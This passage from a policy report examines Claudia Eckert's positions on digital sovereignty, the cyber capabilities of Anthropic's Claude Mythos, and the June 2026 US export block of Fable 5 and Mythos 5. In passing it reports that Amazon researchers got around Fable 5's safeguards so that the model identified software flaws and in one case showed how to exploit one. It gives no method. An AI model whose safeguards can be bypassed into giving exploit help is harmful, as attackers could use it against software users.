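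The group thought better defence could destroy the attackers' business model in the medium to long term by making attacks cost more than they earn, but it offered no calculation. The idea is plausible for criminals, who want money, but much less so for states that attack for espionage or sabotage.

### What the group asked of government

The group made five recommendations and matched them to line numbers in the new federal government's coalition agreement. It named the interior, research and digital ministries as responsible and expected the BSI to play an important part.

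The group wanted the government to fund research into new kinds of AI, especially smaller models trained on the knowledge of a single industry or authority, and into trustworthy AI tools for cybersecurity. It also asked for ways to adapt existing powerful models and run them securely on existing cloud services. A pilot project would then produce a blueprint for AI in public administration. The group thought that a first version, using only public data, could be running within weeks.

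The remaining recommendation extended the 2019 certification proposals to generative AI. Since models change quickly, the group wanted automated tests that continue while a system is in use, and mathematical proofs for the most critical components. It admitted that such proofs are hard to apply to large systems. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI security institute, according to *Bitkom zum KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026). The institute could run the tests, but researchers still have to develop the methods.

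Eckert's institute already does the kind of research the group wanted to expand. It leads AIgenCY, a project on generative AI in cybersecurity funded by the federal research ministry and described in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Generative AI in cyberspace*. Bavaria is providing €30 million and Fraunhofer another €15 million for a project on AI in signal processing, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI*.

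The group did not list dependence on foreign models as a security risk. It called for reducing that dependence in two recommendations and in its conclusion, but mainly to give Europe more control and German companies a market. It came closest to a security argument when it discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek. Outsiders did not know what data the developers had used, the answers were subject to Chinese censorship, and Australia and Italy had banned the model from government offices. Even so, the group thought the model's design might be a useful example for European developers.

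It did not consider that a provider or its government might cut off access. This gap is surprising after the 2019 warning about kill switches. eco's *Anthropic Embargo* (2026) reported that US export controls led Anthropic to block two of its models worldwide in June 2026. The administration project would not solve this problem either if it ran on an American company's cloud.

### What Claude Mythos changed

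On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reported that the BSI expected significant consequences for the threat situation.

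To attack a system, an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic's researchers most. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and his colleagues designed tests of this ability on about 900 flaws and analysed the results, while Anthropic and OpenAI ran the tests on their own models. At the same press briefing as Rieck, Holz said that Mythos had produced working exploits for about 160 of the flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about 120, within two hours and without human help. A person can need days or weeks for the harder ones. Older models produced none, and the new ones had more trouble when the researchers switched on additional protection.

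Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, reached different conclusions about the two abilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on that index, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported more than three and a half times as many serious vulnerabilities as in an average month of 2025. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms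 and was better at identifying which flaws matter.

The Working Group was right that models would help attackers find flaws and develop attacks faster. Its forecast of a drastic rise in attacks had less support at first. A month after the release, early fears of a wave of hacking looked exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), although few people had access to the model at the time. Rieck thought attackers had a moderate advantage for now, but that software would probably become safer once defenders had dealt with the many newly discovered flaws. The group had hoped for a similar outcome in the longer term.

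Other judgements were soon out of date. In June 2025 the group considered generative AI "demonstrably limited" at finding flaws through static analysis, which examines a program without running it. This may still be defensible as a statement about that one method, but a minister would have taken it to mean that the danger was further off than it was. The group also wrote that nobody yet used AI that could find flaws by itself and work out attacks and countermeasures. Within ten months, Anthropic's partners were using a model that could do much of this.

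Many specialists underestimated how quickly AI's cyber abilities would develop. Sven Herpig, one of the experts consulted for the acatech paper, had expected language models to acquire such abilities eventually but was surprised that it happened so soon, according to the think tank interface. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

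The group's advice on known flaws also needs correcting. It assumed that AI attack tools build on publicly known vulnerabilities, so a company that manages these well can block large classes of automated attacks. But Mythos also finds unknown ones. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos can turn such a flaw into an exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A company that installs updates once a month could therefore be exposed for most of that month. This strengthens the case for automation that Eckert presented in Munich.

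The evidence is mixed on the group's claim that expensive proprietary models have only a "fleeting" lead. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that models anyone can download were catching up, and Holz thought they might reach a similar level within three to six months. But even a short lead is valuable when an exploit takes only hours. The open models from Mistral, the French company the group had named as a European alternative, solved none of Holz's tasks.

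This also raises doubts about the group's preference for small, specialised models. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill in programming and reasoning, not to special training in security. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Mythos found, but recognising a flaw is easier after someone else has found it. Small models may be good enough to check a company's products for known problems, as Eckert proposed in her talk. European defenders who want to find unknown flaws before attackers do will probably need access to the largest models.

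## Her positions as acatech president, July 2025 to December 2026

As president of acatech, Eckert has spoken more about innovation policy than about cyberattacks and defences against them. The best evidence of her own views is a signed article in the magazine of the engineering association VDE and a long interview with the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, of which she is a member, both from early 2026. She was still head of AISEC then, but the institute now describes her as its former director in its blog's introduction to Eckert and Müller's *ChatGPT — the hot new tool for hackers?*, so she may have left the post since.

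### The High-Tech Agenda

The federal cabinet adopted the High-Tech Agenda on 30 July 2025, four weeks after Eckert took office. It concentrates research funding on six fields, including AI, quantum technologies and microelectronics. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech published by the Bundesregierung (2025) that the agenda served competitiveness, value creation and technological sovereignty.

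The research ministry has set aside €18 billion for the agenda from 2025 to 2029. In *Innovation policy*, Eckert (2026) took this as a sign of political will, but added that "politics does not create innovation". In her view, companies are the central actors, since they already account for more than two thirds of German spending on research and development. The state should provide computing capacity, make data easier to use and spend public money in ways that attract private investment. She mentioned sovereignty once, writing that Germany needs this research to "act more sovereignly" and set its own standards. She had also made the point about standards in the 2019 paper, but this time she did not mention the ability to inspect imports, which had mattered most in that paper.

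In the February interview with Akademie Aktuell, *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck* (2026), she said she was "very satisfied" with the agenda's ambition but saw gaps in its choice of fields. She argued that Germany's strength is production as a whole, not only cars, so the government should also look at materials and manufacturing. She wanted it to close the gaps when it revises the agenda, if not before.

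She criticised the slow pace of research funding more sharply. A typical funded project runs for three years and ends at technology readiness level 4, roughly a prototype that works in the laboratory. She wanted programmes that start and evaluate faster, stop sooner when something fails, and involve companies from the beginning. Universities make the problem worse by judging researchers on their publications, so anyone who leaves to found a company risks their academic career. She proposed leave for founders and a way back into research.

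She also said that a fusion power plant takes 30 or 40 years to develop, while politicians think in legislative periods. Quick evaluation could easily end a slow project that would have succeeded later, and she did not explain how a ministry should tell such a project from a failing one. Her complaint about slowness does have support from the opposition. In May 2026, eleven Green politicians mocked the research minister in *Von der Agenda zu Hightech* for celebrating the agenda's "rocket speed" while its implementation risked getting stuck on the launch pad (Lübcke, Asar and colleagues, 2026).

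### Resilience and dual use

An interviewer asked Eckert whether Germany is prepared for attacks on critical infrastructure, and she replied, "No, we are not adequately prepared." She said energy, transport and health services cannot be sealed off completely because they have to be open and connected to work, so operators need ways to keep basic functions running during an attack. She listed alternative energy sources, backup communication networks and duplicate IT systems, for example in hospitals. She also said other municipal utilities should be able to step in if one fails.

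IT specialists already think this way, she said, because any system that people can use is also open to attack. They plan how to stop one failure from causing another, isolate the affected parts, and shut down and restart systems in an orderly way. In critical infrastructure, this approach often fails because of cost. She called for much more investment but did not say who should pay. That omission matters because a backup system earns nothing while idle, and a small hospital or utility will probably not buy one without a legal duty or a subsidy.

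She linked resilience to defence through "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. She considers the term outdated, since almost everything in computer science is dual use from the start. A knife can cut cucumbers or serve as a weapon, depending on intention and context. She instead proposes "dual use by design", in which developers ask at the beginning whether their work could have military relevance and what would happen if someone misused it. Their answers might change the design. For example, a drone may need a sturdier power supply, and a system that nobody can physically reach later may need stricter approval.

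Some of this work requires secrecy, which conflicts with the openness that researchers want. Eckert didn't think that every scientist could or should deal with such questions, so she proposed special centres. Her example was the innovation centre on a former air base at Erding, near Munich, where TUM (her own university), the German Aerospace Center and other institutions work with the armed forces on defence research. Bavaria is also funding a "Defence Lab" there. She called Erding a beginning. The centre was still under construction, so its results can't be judged yet.

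The two halves of this proposal don't fit together very well. If nearly all technology is dual use, a few centres can take in only a small part of it, and the many researchers outside them will still have to decide what to publish. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a technology, and their ability to do so was the main attraction of the open chip designs the Working Group had recommended.

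### Two meetings on AI sovereignty

Eckert chaired the 16th meeting of the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme between the adoption of the agenda and June 2026. The members and research minister Dorothee Bär discussed how to strengthen technological sovereignty in AI. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the plans included better access to computing capacity, data and AI chips, at least one "AI gigafactory" (a very large data centre for training models), and support for models that handle images and sound as well as text. The members asked for measurable targets and coordination between ministries. The published account does not attribute any statements to Eckert.

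The agenda already had one measurable target, to generate at least ten percent of economic output with AI by 2030. But this measures how much AI Germany uses, so German companies could reach it with American models alone and end up more dependent than before.

The 17th meeting, on 22 June 2026, dealt with the government's new AI roadmap of 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures. In the one contribution from Eckert that Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026) reports, she highlighted how detailed the roadmap was and asked the government to consider early how the measures depend on one another. Her point is modest but practical, since a gigafactory is of little use without chips, electricity and a team able to train a model. In a talk at the same meeting, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of TU Darmstadt warned that AI agents could automate attacks on an unprecedented scale.

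On the day of the meeting, nobody in Germany could use the two newest models from Anthropic. The platform's account does not mention this.

### The June 2026 block

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw.

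On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter against the method Amazon had found. Foreign partners were still waiting for access to Mythos 5.

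The security case for the block looks weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in this result, but Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, was also sceptical. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, he pointed out that users can get around the safeguards of every leading model to some extent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That explanation is less reassuring for European customers than a technical fault would have been.

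### How ENISA got access

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer than 19 days. In April 2026, the BSI was the only one of eight European security authorities surveyed by Politico that had been in contact with Anthropic about the first Mythos model, and it could not use the model either. heise online's *Anthropic* explained that the EU had no legal leverage because its laws covered only models on the EU market, and Anthropic had not offered Mythos there.

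By early June Anthropic was prepared to include ENISA in its programme for selected partners. They were still negotiating the terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The export controls followed, but a meeting planned before them was still scheduled for 18 June, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported.

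On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. OpenAI had given the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The delay was therefore partly due to Anthropic's choices, and export controls can explain only a few weeks of it.

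ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original model months earlier, reportedly did not receive 5.1 either.

### Which of her remedies would have helped?

Eckert does not appear to have commented publicly on the block, so applying her published remedies to it is an inference. She might weigh them differently.

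Certification would not have kept either model running, because a testing laboratory cannot overrule an export control. In this case, Amazon's researchers set off the withdrawal by finding the kind of weakness that independent testers look for. The "permit list" that Eckert and Ploss proposed in 2022 might have done more, because suppliers would also have been assessed for their exposure to political influence. Buyers would have had a warning that Washington could stop the service, but they would still have needed a substitute.

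Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not fall under the controls and could substitute for most tasks. But a second American supplier offers little protection against the American government, and a Chinese one raises the doubts about training data and censorship that the Working Group had raised about DeepSeek. A model that a company can download and run on its own computers offers better protection, because nobody else can switch off the copy. The company would first need to know whether the model was safe to use, which certification could help establish.

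Redundancy is probably the cheapest remedy. A company can plan for a weaker model to take over its most urgent work. Similarly, when Anthropic's filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. The June block was a fairly mild test because it began three days after the release, when few customers can have come to rely on either model. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more damage.

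These remedies would not have solved ENISA's problem. The agency needed to examine Mythos, a model that could find flaws in European software, but Anthropic would not let it. Eckert's programme starts from technology that Europe imports, whereas Mythos could endanger European systems even if no one in Europe bought it. Her demand for independent judgement is especially relevant here, but no laboratory can judge a model without access to it.

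The EU has started working on this. The European Commission announced in July that it would draw up a blueprint with ENISA for access to advanced models and build a secure test platform. It also plans an EU evaluation capacity for 2027, which is close to the laboratories the Working Group had wanted since 2019. A July text published by the Council of the EU treats access to such models as a question of technological sovereignty and warns against creating new dependencies. It will be hard to gain access without creating such dependencies while all the models in question are American. Since August the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, so it no longer depends entirely on a company's goodwill.

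### Plattner's programme

In July 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner put forward a more interventionist programme with Fritzi Köhler-Geib of the Bundesbank's executive board and Kristina Sinemus, the digital minister of Hesse. Because it is a joint position, it does not necessarily match Plattner's own on every point. Their paper, *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, started from much the same premise as Eckert, that no government can build a fully independent supply chain for chips in the medium or long term.

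They proposed an EU-wide framework contract through which all public bodies could buy from leading European cloud providers, and a parallel contract with two or three American ones. They rated each contract's effect on sovereignty from 1 to 5, giving the European one 5 and the American one 4. They do not explain the second score, which is surprisingly high, but they may think that joint purchasing would let public bodies impose better terms. They also wanted a law that could oblige operators of critical infrastructure to use sovereign providers in some cases. That goes further than compulsory certification, because it could exclude an American service that had passed every test.

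The clearest difference is over AI models. The Working Group had mainly favoured small, specialised ones. Plattner and her co-authors want those too, but propose adding an "AI Airbus", a joint company that would develop a leading European language model. Two to four countries would each contribute an experienced firm and starting capital, and the EU would then pay the company for the model. Köhler-Geib cited the June block in support, arguing in the Bundesbank's *Interview with Fritzi Köhler-Geib* that Europe must develop its own models if it has no access to ones with such capabilities.

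The block strengthens the case for a large European model, but the comparison with Airbus is less encouraging. Those who make it say Airbus started in 1970 and was an established global competitor by the 1990s, whereas an AI model can fall behind within months. Vincent Ginis, Andres Algaba and Brecht Verbeken, professors in Brussels, dismissed the idea of a quick European Mythos in the newspaper *De Standaard*, writing that the gap is too large to close overnight and the price is high.

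Testing imported technology plays only a small part in Plattner's programme, which relies more on bargaining power. Europe would find out where other countries depend on its products and use that dependence to negotiate guaranteed chip supplies with the United States, China and Taiwan. Eckert's wish to strengthen materials science and other less visible fields would suit this strategy, although she justified it on economic grounds. The internet industry association eco combined the two approaches after the block. According to eco, its board member Norbert Pohlmann said that Europe must be able to develop, operate and audit powerful models itself.

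### Does controlled use make dependence worse?

Markus Beckedahl, a digital rights campaigner, thinks that managed dependence is still dependence, and that it grows. In *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026), he compared the German government to a smoker who buys another carton of cigarettes in order to quit. He argues that after each shock, such as the Snowden revelations of 2013 or the June block, politicians talk about alternatives only until the immediate danger passes. A year later, they have another practical reason to stay with the American supplier, and leaving has become harder.

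He also doubted that controlled use gives much control. Germany's intelligence services are to exchange secrets through Google's cloud software under their own supervision, but he argued that they remain open to blackmail through software updates. The Working Group similarly said that a single test before installation was not enough. According to Beckedahl, the federal government pays Microsoft almost €500 million a year for licences but invests only low tens of millions of euros in alternatives.

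Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, which discusses the government's cooperation with the American chipmaker Nvidia, announced on 19 October 2026. They considered the cooperation sensible because Europe lacks the hardware to train and run AI, and they saw Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications. Without foreign chips, European developers would fall further behind and have less to offer as an alternative later. They added that the cooperation was no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. Küsters likewise warned Europe against responding to the block with "unrealistic plans".

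This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop using American technology now, but Beckedahl wanted the state, as the country's largest IT customer, to place reliable orders with European and open-source suppliers. The Working Group asked for much the same in 2019. Controlled use can lead to more independence if spending on alternatives also rises, and by Beckedahl's figures that spending has hardly begun to rise. His argument is stronger on this point, though he objects more to how the government has carried out the policy than to Eckert's version of it.

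### Industry or the public?

Other critics ask whom digital sovereignty should serve. Jasmin Ehbauer and Michael Kolain complained that civil society had hardly any voice at the government's digital summit in autumn 2026 and that German digital policy was mainly industrial policy. Merz had told the summit that "AI is social policy", and *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) contrasted this with his government's actions. In *Digitale Souveränität*, Blankertz (2026) argued that the EU's plans copy Donald Trump's belief in the right of the strongest and even deepen dependence. She also argued that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft use the word "sovereignty" to sell more chips and data centres. She wanted people to shape technology collectively for the common good.

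Eckert's January article partly supports these critics. She wrote that success depends on science, industry, start-ups and politics working together, and left out trade unions, consumers and civil society. Her academy is also built around cooperation with business, and it says its two presidents embody that cooperation.

The economic defence is that Europe cannot control technology that nobody in Europe can make or pay for. Germany's Commission on Competition and Artificial Intelligence (Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz) defined sovereignty as self-determined action rather than isolation, and said that companies need freedom and investment more than state protection. This explains why companies have to take part, but not why others should have so little say.

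Plattner and her co-authors have a better reply, because they include the public in the programme. They proposed a pact between unions, employers and the government on retraining, transparent use of AI and protecting entry-level jobs, along with a national campaign to teach people about AI. Members of Eckert's steering committee had also wanted the High-Tech Agenda to pay more attention to liability, public acceptance and social effects. Eckert has not presented her work on resilience as an answer, but it is probably her best one, because patients benefit more than any technology company does when a hospital keeps running through a cyberattack.
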